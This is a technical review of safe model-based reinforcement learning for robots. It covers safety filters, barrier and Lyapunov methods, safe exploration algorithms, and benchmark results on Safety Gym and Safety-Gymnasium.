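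For the cart, the safe set is every state in which it is standing still. When the cart has 5 free cells ahead and a speed of 3, the task policy proposes staying at 3. The cart could not then stop in time, so the filter brakes to 2 and plans to slow to 1 and then 0. If the solver finds no plan at the next step, the cart can carry out the rest of the old one. The filter therefore always has a fallback if it had a valid plan at the start and the model is accurate.

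A short horizon makes this filter more restrictive, although it can lead an ordinary planner to choose unsafe actions. Every plan must end with the cart stopped, so with two-step plans the filter never lets the cart exceed a speed of 1.

Control barrier functions can do a similar job without planning ahead. The designer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. In discrete time, the filter picks the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

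h(s_(t+1)) ≥ (1 − α) h(s_t), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

At α = 0.1, a margin of 10 metres can shrink to 9 in one step, but no further. The margin can approach zero but never falls below it, provided some action always satisfies the condition. The distance that would be left after full braking works as h. The current distance to the wall doesn't, because a fast car 10 metres away can't stay at least 9 metres away after the next step.

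*Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) lists control barrier functions and predictive control among the main ways to build safety constraints into learned controllers. But *Pixels to Proofs* points out that the classical versions of both usually need a known state, known dynamics and a safe set specified by hand. If the model is wrong, a plan that is predicted to end in the safe set may end in a collision. Robust versions add a margin for model error, which helps only if the designer knows how large the error can be.

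### Filters that work from camera images

It is hard to write an equation for the moment when sweets are bound to fall out of an open bag, but people can easily label pictures of a spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a classifier on such labels. It gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), positive if the state is safe and negative if the robot has already failed. They then use reachability analysis, a method from control theory, to find the states from which failure is unavoidable. The safety value of a state is

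V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)},

where z′ is the latent state that follows action a. V is the lowest margin on the safest available course. If the margins on that course are 0.8, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, V is −0.2 and the robot is bound to fail. An ordinary safety critic instead adds up the costs of one particular policy.

The method learns V and a backup policy by reinforcement learning inside a fixed world model, so this stage causes no real-world failures. In use, the filter predicts the next latent state and switches to the backup policy if V is at or below a small threshold. When outcomes are random, the method averages V over the possible next states, which can hide a rare disaster. If the safest action has a 90% chance of leading to V = 0.6 and a 10% chance of V = −1, the average is still 0.44.

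In a simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. A DreamerV3 policy that was penalized for toppling them failed in 36% of 50 trials. With the latent safety filter, it failed in 20% and completed the task in the rest. A filter with an SQRL critic, trained in the same world model, failed in 28% of trials at a risk threshold of 0.1. At 0.05 it failed in 22%, but the robot also left the task unfinished in 70%. With so few trials, chance could explain the difference between 28% and 20%. The latent filter's clearer advantage is that it reduced failures while still letting the robot finish the task.

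On a real robot arm, the team filtered a policy that had learned to lift a bag of Skittles by its closed end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four trials, it spilled only one sweet. The filter had little effect on a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 trials with or without it.

This filter needs examples of failure. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed spills, and people labelled the images by hand. The filter still worked with other colours of Skittles bag and a different table covering, but it failed with two of the three kinds of M&M's bag tested, which are stiffer. It began to intervene for one of those two, but too late. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old ones, but the dynamics model had not been trained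 on how the new bags move. They claim no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the safety value can all be wrong.

### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

Missing data can make a filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on a simulated car that never turned right, the filter treated states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show the more dangerous case, a filter that is too permissive, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their world model had no recordings of a car entering a forbidden zone. When an action would take the car into that zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place instead, so the filter approved the action.

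Their filter, UNISafe, trains an ensemble to predict the next latent state and measures the disagreement u between its members. It treats any transition with u above a threshold ε as a failure by using the margin

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive scaling constant. The backup policy then learns to avoid both known failures and situations that the world model can't predict reliably.

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, which derives a threshold from held-out data. For example, if 99 calibration trajectories each have an uncertainty score, the threshold could be the 90th smallest score. A new trajectory from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below it. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't limit the chance of missing an unfamiliar danger. They state that their guarantee covers only this component, not the safety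 of the whole system. Ensemble members can also agree on a wrong prediction.

A filter's ability to recognise unsafe states depends heavily on its threshold. In one car experiment, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% with a threshold 0.3 higher.

On another simulated block task, with 1,000 starting positions, the robot failed in 41% of trials without a filter, 30% with the earlier latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe intervened in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the earlier filter, and left 8% of trials unfinished, compared with 1%. A version that measured total uncertainty, including randomness, failed in 18% of trials but left 28% unfinished. With another filter, which learned only from successful trials and treated everything unfamiliar as a failure, the robot failed in 28% of trials. Uncertainty can therefore partly replace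 failure labels, but using both gave the best results.

### Planning with a measured margin for error

*Pixels to Proofs* uses conformal prediction to bound the world model's errors, and uses a planner that allows for them instead of a filter. Its method, SLS², compares the model's predictions with recorded transitions and calculates an error region that should contain a new prediction error with a chosen probability. Around each plan, the planner computes a tube that contains every latent state the robot could reach if each error stays within its region. The plan must include feedback that corrects deviations, and the whole tube must stay in states that a classifier labels safe and that resemble the calibration data. A separate calibration on images of violations sets the classifier's threshold.

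The team tested SLS² in three simulated tasks. One arm had to avoid a range of joint angles, another had to keep its gripper below 9 centimetres while moving a cube, and a pair of arms had to carry a rope over an obstacle. The table shows the share of trials without a violation, based on about 35 trials for each method on each task.

| Method | Joint angle | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94% | 100% |
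| Constrained planner without tubes | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| Planner without constraints | 0% | 0% | 54% |

The second planner used the same constraints without a margin for error, so its results show that the tubes made a large difference in the cube and rope tasks. The latent filter did no better than the unconstrained planner in the cube task and worse in the rope task, although the latter gap could be chance with so few trials. This version of the filter was built for the SLS² paper, so the figures may understate what a well-tuned one can do. They still show that adding a filter doesn't guarantee fewer violations.

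Under the theorem, the latent states and actions stay inside the tube for the length of the plan with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that errors during use follow the same pattern as in the calibration data, the planner's error regions are large enough, and its linear approximation of the dynamics holds. However, the planner chooses its own actions and may favour those for which the model's predictions are too optimistic. According to the appendix, the calibration data also came from the same expert rollouts that trained the models. If any transitions were used for both, the measured errors would be too small.

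The theorem also doesn't rule out physical violations, because the classifier can mistake an unsafe state inside the tube for a safe one. In the rope task, the team set the permitted error level to 0.4. If this is the δ of the theorem, the guarantee is 60% for a ten-step plan, and the recorded rope trips average about 80 steps. The 100% safety rate in that task is therefore an experimental result that the theorem doesn't explain.

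SLS² took 0.65 seconds to plan each step of the rope task, which was recorded at 20 steps per second. The latent safety filter made 15 decisions per second on the real arm. The real-robot tests of SLS² used only the basic planner, without safety constraints or tubes.

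## Can an agent stay safe while it is still learning?

A cost model learns from recorded accidents, which do no harm in simulation. Learning is harder for a robot in the real world, because it seems to have to encounter a danger before it can learn about it from data.

Methods for safe exploration get round this problem by giving the agent some information in advance. In most of them, an engineer specifies what counts as unsafe and supplies a cautious policy that is safe at least near the starting point. The agent then has to learn only how the system moves. Even that requires assuming that similar states and actions have similar outcomes. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) make this assumption in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* because, if the dynamics could change abruptly, a slight change in the policy might lead to drastically different behaviour,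 and no amount of data from safe states would rule that out.

### Regions that a system cannot leave

A marble in a bowl loses height as it rolls and friction slows it, so it never climbs over the rim and finally rests at the bottom. A Lyapunov function v plays the part of the marble's energy. It is zero at a goal state and positive everywhere else. Let f(x, a) be the state that follows state x when the agent takes action a, and suppose that under a policy π

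v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

for every state x, other than the goal, where v(x) ≤ c. A system that starts in this set of states then stays in it for ever and eventually reaches the goal. Control engineers call such a set a region of attraction. The condition covers only one step, so nobody has to simulate the whole future to check it.

Finding a suitable v is difficult in general. A mechanical system's energy is often a good candidate. Berkenkamp and colleagues instead use the total future penalty for being away from the goal, which falls as the system gets closer.

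Safety here means staying inside the region of attraction, because the policy may be unable to bring the agent back if it leaves. This definition doesn't involve a cost budget.

### Certifying a region with a learned model

The agent doesn't know f exactly. Berkenkamp and colleagues combine a rough physical model with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an outcome μ(x, a) and an uncertainty σ(x, a), which is small near recorded data and larger elsewhere. They assume the true next state is always within βσ of the prediction, for some known factor β. The agent certifies a state only if v falls for every next state in that range.

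Consider a system with one state variable x and its goal at 0. The model predicts that the next state under the current policy is 0.8x, with an error of at most 0.1|x| + 0.05x². Take v(x) = |x|. In the worst case, the next state is at a distance of

0.8|x| + 0.1|x| + 0.05x² = 0.9|x| + 0.05x²

from the goal. This is less than |x| when 0.05|x| < 0.1, so the agent can certify every state with |x| below 2. At x = 3 the model predicts a move to 2.4, which would be fine, but the worst case is 3.15, so the agent can't rule out that the system drifts away.

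Now suppose that new data halve the error. The worst case becomes 0.85|x| + 0.025x², and the certified region triples to |x| < 6 because the policy's pull towards the goal now exceeds the possible error by much more.

To collect such data, the agent has to try unfamiliar actions. It can take any action whose worst-case next state is still inside the certified region, even one that moves away from the goal, because the policy can bring the system back from there. Suppose the agent in the example can push the next state outwards by exactly 1. This is allowed from x = 1, where the worst case is 0.95 + 1 = 1.95, but not from x = 1.5, where the worst case is about 2.46, which is outside the region.

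The full method repeats four steps:

1. Improve the policy under the current model, with a penalty where v might not fall.
2. Find the largest region in which v is certain to fall under this policy.
3. Among the states and actions that cannot take the system out of this region, choose the pair with the most uncertain outcome.
4. Bring the system to that state, take the action, and add the result to the data.

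A computer can't check infinitely many states, so the second step checks only the points of a grid and requires an extra margin at each point, large enough to cover the states between them.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region always lies inside the true region of attraction and no measurement takes the system out of it. They also prove that the agent eventually explores at least as much as an ideal explorer that starts with the same safe set and knows the dynamics there to within a small error. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues had already shown how to explore this way with a fixed controller in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016). The 2017 method also improves the policy as it explores.

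### The pendulum and the limits of the method

The test was a simulated pendulum that had to be balanced upright by a motor too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The initial physical model had too small a mass and no friction, so the first policy pushed too weakly and was stable only for small deviations. After 50 measurements, a small neural-network policy had a larger certified region and controlled the pendulum far better. The pendulum never fell.

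The grid makes the method hard to use on more complex machines. With 100 points per state variable, the pendulum's angle and speed require 10,000 checks, while a drone with 12 state variables would require 10^24. The method also chooses the exact state for its next measurement and assumes the agent can reach it. Wendl and colleagues describe this as relying on a manual reset of the system at every time step.

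The experiment didn't fully follow the theory either. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 because the values from the proof would have made learning slow. With β = 2, v very probably falls at any one state, but there is no longer a high-probability guarantee that it falls at all states at once. They also gave up the guarantee that exploration would be thorough.

A region of attraction suits tasks with one resting state, such as balancing. It is less useful for a delivery robot, which has to keep moving between places and may be allowed a few minor collisions.

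### A Lyapunov function for a cost budget

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same mathematical tool for a different purpose. Their Lyapunov function L bounds the expected cost still to come in a CMDP. It must satisfy

L(s_0) ≤ d

at the starting state, where d is the cost budget, and the policy must satisfy

c(s) + E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s)

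at every state until the episode ends, where L is zero. Adding up the second condition along a trip shows that the expected total cost is at most L(s_0), and therefore at most d. A constraint on the whole episode has become a separate limit at each state. This limit is linear in the probabilities with which the policy chooses its actions, which makes it easy to enforce.

Constructing L requires a baseline policy that already meets the budget. Suppose the baseline has an expected cost of 2, its trips last 10 steps on average, and the budget is 5. One option is to spread the unused 3 units evenly, which allows 0.3 per step. L(s) is then the baseline's expected remaining cost plus 0.3 for each expected remaining step, so L(s_0) is 2 + 3 = 5. At each state, the new policy may choose actions for which the expected value of L at the next state is at most 0.3 higher than under the baseline. The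 new policy can then serve as the next baseline.

Every policy in this sequence meets the budget, whereas a Lagrangian method may exceed it many times before it converges. But the guarantee holds only if L is exact. When the dynamics are unknown, Chow and colleagues estimate L with neural networks, and if the estimate is too low, the policy could exceed its budget unnoticed.

Their algorithms choose actions by comparing estimated values, which is difficult when an action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) addresses this problem.

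### Planning a way back under uncertainty

An agent doesn't need a grid over all states if it checks only the states it might reach. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) presents SafeMPC, a planner that checks only those states. Like Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter, SafeMPC needs a known safe region and a backup controller for that region. For a car, the region might be the middle of the lane at moderate speed.

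SafeMPC predicts sets of states instead of single states. It uses the current state and the first planned action to compute an ellipsoid that contains every next state within the Gaussian process's confidence interval. It then computes each later ellipsoid from the previous one, also allowing for approximation errors. As in SLS², feedback in the plan keeps these sets from growing too quickly. A plan is acceptable if all its ellipsoids satisfy the constraints and the last one lies inside the safe region.

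If the planner finds no acceptable plan at the next time step, it continues with the previous one, as the filter does. Koller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never breaks a constraint, however long it runs.

Unlike SafeMPC, the predictive safety filter corrects an action that another policy has chosen. Koller and colleagues give an example of why the closest safe action can be a poor choice. A robot at position 0 can step left, stay or step right. Position −1 would earn a reward of 2 but is forbidden, and position 1 earns 1. The task policy chooses to step left, the filter substitutes the closest safe action, which is to stay, and the robot remains at 0 forever. SafeMPC avoids this by planning two trajectories that share their first action. The shorter one leads back to the safe region and the longer one pursues the task, so SafeMPC can choose to step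 right instead of staying.

The length of the return trajectory affects how well the agent explores. In a pendulum test, the agent learned little with one-step returns, because it could never go more than one step outside the safe region. It explored best with four steps. With five, the predicted ellipsoids were at first so large that the planner rejected most of the interesting actions.

In another simulated test, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal 0.4 metres before the end of its rail. The comparison planner, cautious MPC, limited the predicted probability of breaking a constraint but had no return trajectory or backup. The table covers 48 runs for each setting. The task score is the sum of squared distances from the goal during the final episode, so lower is better. It excludes failed runs.

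| Steps planned for the task | Failures, cautious MPC | Failures, SafeMPC | Task score, cautious MPC | Task score, SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With the longest horizon, SafeMPC avoided all failures in 48 runs and did the task almost as well, though its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. The team also made the task easier by designing the backup controller from the cart's true equations, which an engineer with a new machine wouldn't have. β was fixed at 2, as in the 2017 pendulum experiment.

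### Measuring the margin instead of deriving it

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, and Koller and colleagues used at most 150 training points. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, replace the Gaussian process with a simpler regression model. In their method, SafeCARL, the learned dynamics have the form

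next state = F(x) + G(x)u,

where u is the control input. Such dynamics are called control-affine. F and G can be complicated functions of the state, but doubling u doubles its effect, as it does for many robot arms, carts and drones.

In SafeCARL, a planner proposes an action, and a filter based on a control barrier function corrects it if necessary. The filter adds a margin S to the usual barrier condition to cover errors in the learned dynamics. SafeCARL sets S by adaptive conformal prediction, which continually adjusts the margin to the latest prediction errors. Ordinary conformal calibration would not be valid here, because an agent that keeps changing its model and behaviour produces data unlike the calibration data. The learned model's control-affine form makes the filter's problem convex in SafeCARL's tests, so solving it takes about 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 milliseconds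 for a model without this structure.

Zhou and colleagues gave the agent a wrong mass and, for a simulated drone, added wind. They ran each method 100 times and counted a run as safe only if the system stayed within its limits in every training episode. With the margin, all the cart-pole runs and 98% of the drone runs were safe. Without it, the same filter kept 19% of the cart-pole runs safe and none of the drone runs. Most violations were small, and even a small error can cause one when a filter lets the system go right up to its limit.

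The theorem applies the target failure probability of at most 2% to each time step. If every step had an independent 2% chance of failure, only 13% of 100-step episodes would be safe. The measured results are much better than this guarantee, but they come only from simulation, and the drone's safety limit covered only its height and vertical speed.

### ActSafe: expanding a set of safe policies

A robot that learns from camera images has no short list of state variables from which an engineer could build a Lyapunov or barrier function. *ActSafe* (As et al., 2024) therefore certifies whole policies. Its agent starts with at least one policy known to meet the cost budget, for example from a simulator or demonstrations. The agent also maintains a set of plausible dynamics models and calculates the highest expected cost that any of them predicts for a policy.

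In the theoretical version, the agent may add a new policy to the safe set if

(worst-case cost of a policy already in the set) + (distance between the two policies) ≤ d.

The distance measures how much the new policy's different actions could add to the cost. Suppose the budget is 5, the known policy has a worst-case cost of 3, and the new policy is at a distance of 2.5. The sum is 5.5, so the agent cannot try the new policy yet. It runs the known policy again, learns more about the dynamics, and lowers that policy's worst-case cost to 2.4. The sum is now 4.9, so the agent can try the new policy.

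An agent that only pursues reward might never collect the data needed to lower this worst case. ActSafe therefore begins with an expansion phase, in which it ignores the task and picks the safe policy that visits the states where its model is most uncertain. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward within the safe set.

The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode has an expected cost within the budget. It also bounds how many episodes the agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. This bound is loose, since it grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64.

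In tests by As and colleagues on simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, a version of ActSafe with Gaussian processes incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the model's average prediction did incur costs, as did an exploration method without safety constraints. Both earned more reward than ActSafe in the end because they were less cautious.

For camera images, As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural world models like those in the Dreamer family. The agent looks for policies that meet the budget under every model in the ensemble, and no longer uses an explicit safe set. They also dropped the requirement to be safe from the first step, because they consider it impractical to ensure safety with a randomly initialised network and no other knowledge. Their agent first collected data for 200,000 steps (200 episodes in Safety Gym) without any penalty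 for violations, which they compare to a supervised trial period in a controlled place.

After that period, ActSafe violated the constraint far less than LAMBDA, SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag and CPO, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. The expansion phase was most useful where rewards were rare. In three navigation tasks that gave no reward for approaching the goal, ActSafe did much better than an agent that pursued only reward.

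### SOOPER: handing control to a cautious policy

In its expansion phase, ActSafe explores behaviour that may have little to do with the task. SOOPER (Wendl et al.) explores while doing the task and relies on a cautious prior policy for safety. This policy can come from a simulator or recorded data. It may be slow or clumsy, as long as it stays within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.

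At each step t of a real episode, SOOPER's own policy proposes an action a. The agent then computes

cost so far + γ^t × Q(s, a),

where Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes this action and the prior controls it from then on. The cost so far is discounted in the same way. If the sum is below the budget, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise the prior acts.

Suppose the budget is 5, the cost so far is 3, the discount has reached 0.9 and the pessimistic future cost is 2.5. The sum is 3 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 5.25, which exceeds the budget, so the prior takes over. With a future cost of 2.2, the sum would be 4.98 and the robot could keep using its own policy. Unlike the fixed threshold in SafeDreamer's planner, this rule accounts for how much of the budget has been used.

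SOOPER makes Q pessimistic by adding a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost of every step, which is much easier than searching for the worst plausible model. The proof requires a very large multiple. It is 5,940 when γ = 0.99, β = 2, the state has four variables, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and costs and kernel values are at most 1. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step would then add 5.9 to the predicted cost and use up the whole budget. An agent that used this multiple would probably leave the prior in control until its model was extremely accurate.

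SOOPER trains its own policy in the world model. An imagined rollout ends wherever the prior would take over in reality, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. The policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely earn more than the prior. This addresses the conflict Goodall and Belardinelli found between their task policy and their shield.

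Training also adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so the agent needs no separate expansion phase. Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode meets the budget, with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the average shortfall in reward compared with the best safe policy shrinks towards zero as training continues. ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy and allows poor performance until then.

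In the first set of experiments, SOOPER started from priors trained in simulators with altered dynamics and continued learning with the correct dynamics. The five tasks came from Safety Gym, a racing simulator and a suite of control problems. SOOPER met the constraint throughout training on all five, and improved on the prior at least as much as any other method that met the constraint. It also met the constraint on a cart-pole task with camera images, and on a Safety Gym task where the prior came from 2 million recorded steps.

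The team then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Its commands and the motion-capture measurements of its position arrived with delays. The prior came from a physics simulator. In five training runs, the car ended with roughly twice the prior's reward and met the safety constraint throughout. This is direct evidence that an agent can improve while training on a physical machine without exceeding its safety budget. But the constraint limits the average cost, so with any positive budget the car could meet it and still occasionally touch a tyre.

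### Which guarantees hold for neural networks?

Each guarantee depends on something the designer supplies.

| Method | Guarantee | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov region | The system stays in the region of attraction | A Lyapunov function, a rough model, and a policy that is stable near the goal |
| Lyapunov cost bound | Each new policy meets the expected-cost budget | A policy within budget, and exact values for L |
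| SafeMPC | The system never breaks a constraint | A rough model, and a safe region with a backup controller |
| SafeCARL | The barrier condition holds at each step with a set probability | A barrier function and a rough control-affine model |
| ActSafe | Each episode's policy meets the expected-cost budget | At least one safe policy, and the cost function |
| SOOPER | Each episode meets the expected-cost budget | A prior that is safe under every model plausible at the start |

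A safe starting policy helps an agent that uses neural networks as much as it helps any other agent, but it may be hard to obtain. The image experiments with ActSafe used an unsafe trial period instead.

Apart from the Lyapunov cost bound and SafeCARL, all these proofs assume smooth dynamics, with a known limit on how quickly outcomes can change. The assumption is about the real machine, so it can fail even when the learned model is a smooth neural network, as many are. For example, a robot's velocity changes almost instantly when it hits a wall. ActSafe and SOOPER also assume a smooth cost, but the usual cost jumps from 0 for a safe step to 1 for an unsafe one at the edge of a hazard.

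The same four methods need a model whose confidence intervals contain the true dynamics. A theorem establishes this for Gaussian processes if the designer knows a bound on how complicated the dynamics are. Nobody has proved a comparable result for the ensembles of neural networks in ActSafe and SOOPER. In ActSafe's image version, the set of plausible models consists only of the networks in the ensemble, so it contains the true dynamics only if one of the networks is exactly right. The evidence for the ensembles is experimental. Wendl and colleagues found the disagreement between their networks reliable in practice, and the race-car results support its use for that car and track.

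Even with a perfect dynamics model, the safety guarantees of ActSafe and SOOPER do not cover hazards to which the cost function assigns no cost. ActSafe's theory assumes the cost function is known. SOOPER's set of plausible models covers only the dynamics, although its practical version also learns the cost.

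## How far do violations fall on the standard benchmarks?

By the end of training, the strongest model-based agents take about 95% to 99% fewer unsafe steps than similar agents that ignore safety costs. They do worse over training as a whole, and on some tasks they lose half their reward or more. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots in two closely related benchmarks, Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium.

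### Robots, tasks and hazards

Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym in 2019 with three robots. Point moves on a flat surface and has one motor for driving and another for turning. Car has two wheels with separate motors, which it must coordinate to steer. Doggo has four legs and must learn to walk before it can do anything else.

In the Goal task, the robot travels to a target, which then moves to a new random position. In Push, it moves a box to a series of targets, and in Button, it touches whichever button is lit. The obstacles include hazards (areas of floor the robot must not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins.

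Each task's name combines the robot, the job and a difficulty level. Younger describes PointGoal1 as having eight hazards and one vase, which the robot may touch freely. PointGoal2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and touching a vase counts as a violation.

Safety Gym depended on a software library whose support ended after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt its tasks on a current physics engine and added a race car, a legged robot called Ant, tasks such as running under a speed limit, and more realistic scenes for agents that use cameras.

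Ji and colleagues also mention safe-control-gym, an alternative that lets researchers specify constraints and then disturb a robot's inputs, state or inertial properties. It is useful for testing whether a controller still works when the robot differs from its model. LAMBDA, SafeDreamer and SPOWL were all developed on the navigation tasks of the other two benchmarks, so their main results give little evidence about that kind of robustness.

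### What a budget of 25 allows

An episode normally lasts 1,000 steps, and the usual cost budget is 25. If each unsafe step costs 1, the robot can spend up to 2.5% of its time in violation without exceeding the budget. The budget doesn't limit the number of accidents, because 25 one-step touches cost the same as one 25-step drive through a hazard. In Ji and colleagues' tests, unconstrained PPO had a cost of about 48 on PointGoal1 and about 400 on CarButton1.

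Researchers usually report three measures:

- Return is the total reward in a test episode.
- Episode cost is the total cost in a test episode.
- Cost rate is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps.

The first two are averages over test episodes in which the agent no longer learns. A cost rate of 0.025 during training equals the budget of 25 per 1,000 steps.

In the Goal tasks, the robot's reward is the distance it moves closer to the target, plus 1 when it arrives. If targets are 2 metres away on average, reaching each one adds about 3 to the return, so a return of 27 means the robot reached about nine targets.

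A low cost means little if the return is also low. Episodes start in a safe place, and as Huang and colleagues point out, a robot can avoid all cost by staying there. Something close to this happens in practice. The Lagrangian version of PPO met a cost limit of 25 in 14 of the 20 navigation tasks for which Ji and colleagues give figures, but in six of those 14 it earned less than a tenth of the reward of unconstrained PPO. It did much better in the speed-limit tasks, where it cut cost by 98% and lost 45% of the reward.

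### LAMBDA and the budget of 25

Yarden As and colleagues compared LAMBDA with three model-free methods on six Safety Gym tasks. Only LAMBDA met the budget in all six. PPO-Lagrangian met it in four, the similar TRPO-Lagrangian in three, and CPO in none. The table gives LAMBDA's results, with the cost rate converted to unsafe steps per 1,000 training steps.

| Task | Training steps | Return | Episode cost | Cost per 1,000 training steps |
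|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
| PointGoal2 | 1 million | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 2 million | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
| PointButton1 | 2 million | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 2 million | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

The model-free methods trained for 10 million steps on most tasks and 100 million with Doggo. They also had simulated lidar, whereas LAMBDA had only a camera image. With Doggo, LAMBDA had no information about the robot's joint angles, but it still learned to walk to the targets, while none of the model-free methods earned a positive return. On PointGoal2, LAMBDA earned about three times as much as the best of them. CPO earned more than LAMBDA on CarGoal1, PointPush1 and PointButton1, but exceeded the cost budget on all three.

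On PointPush1, LAMBDA stayed within the budget but didn't learn the task. The box blocks the camera's view of the target while the robot pushes it. The model-free methods didn't have this problem because their simulated lidar could detect the target through objects. LAMBDA also failed without the safety constraint, so the constraint was not the cause. After As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task within its budget.

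On three other tasks, PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and PointButton1, LAMBDA earned about as much reward with the constraint as without it.

### SafeDreamer and nearly zero cost

Huang and colleagues set a cost budget of 2, much stricter than LAMBDA's. They compared agents on PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointPush1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1, using camera images and 2 million training steps. SafeDreamer's trained policy, BSRP-Lag, had a 94.3% lower cost than LAMBDA at a similar reward. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer also matched the reward of DreamerV3, which ignores cost.

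One comparison planner used the real simulator instead of a learned world model, but it planned only 15 steps ahead without a critic and struggled to stay safe among the moving obstacles in PointButton1.

The team also tested BSRP-Lag on two racing tasks. In Car-Racing, the agent sees the track from above, and each step on which a wheel skids adds 1 to the safety cost. In FormulaOne, it drives from a first-person view and has to avoid barriers and fences.

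| Task | DreamerV3 reward | DreamerV3 cost | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | 775.1 | 580.1 | 763.1 | 0.04 | 1.5% |
| FormulaOne | 32.2 | 56.36 | 25.3 | 0.43 | 21% |

Both safety costs fell by more than 99%. DreamerV3 apparently gained little from skidding, so SafeDreamer could avoid it while losing almost no reward. In FormulaOne, the fastest route probably passes closer to the barriers, which would explain the larger loss of reward.

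The third driving test used MetaDrive, a road-traffic simulator in which collisions and leaving the road each cost 1 per step. SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten test drives, with an average cost of 2.2. A version of PPO with a modified reward arrived 72% of the time, with a cost of 14.1. Huang and colleagues report arrivals instead of reward for this test and give no result for DreamerV3, so it is unknown how much performance SafeDreamer gave up for safety. SafeDreamer had learned to wait when traffic was dense and to continue when it cleared.

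This result is less conclusive than the racing ones. The agent was trained and tested on the same road, with only the vehicles' positions changed. An agent with a true success rate of 74% would complete ten drives in a row about 5% of the time. On a real road, an average of two steps per trip spent colliding or off the road would be unacceptable.

### SPOWL and later results

Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with SafeDreamer and several model-free methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. All the agents trained on sensor readings for 5 million steps. The comparison included TD-MPC2, a model-based agent that ignores cost and is the basis for SPOWL's world model.

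| Task | TD-MPC2 reward | TD-MPC2 cost | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost | SPOWL reward | SPOWL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 26.9 | 1.5 |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 | 179.0 | 5.2 | 0 | 13.7 | 4.8 |
| PointPush1 | 20.8 | 34.2 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| PointButton1 | 33.4 | 103.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 | 51.2 | 6.6 | 0 | 31.3 | 1.0 |
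| DoggoGoal1 | 27.9 | 72.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| AntGoal1 | 61.0 | 70.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 38.9 | 2.0 |

SPOWL's safety cost was at least 94% lower than TD-MPC2's on every task. It also earned less reward, from 2% less on PointGoal1 to 50% less on PointGoal2 and 70% less on PointButton1. TD-MPC2 had its highest safety costs on PointGoal2 and PointButton1, which suggests that the quickest routes in those tasks pass through dangerous areas.

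SafeDreamer had zero safety cost on four tasks, but it learned almost nothing on two of them, DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1. It failed on AntGoal1 partly because its training needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and Ant's episodes can end sooner, for example when the robot hasn't yet learned to control its body.

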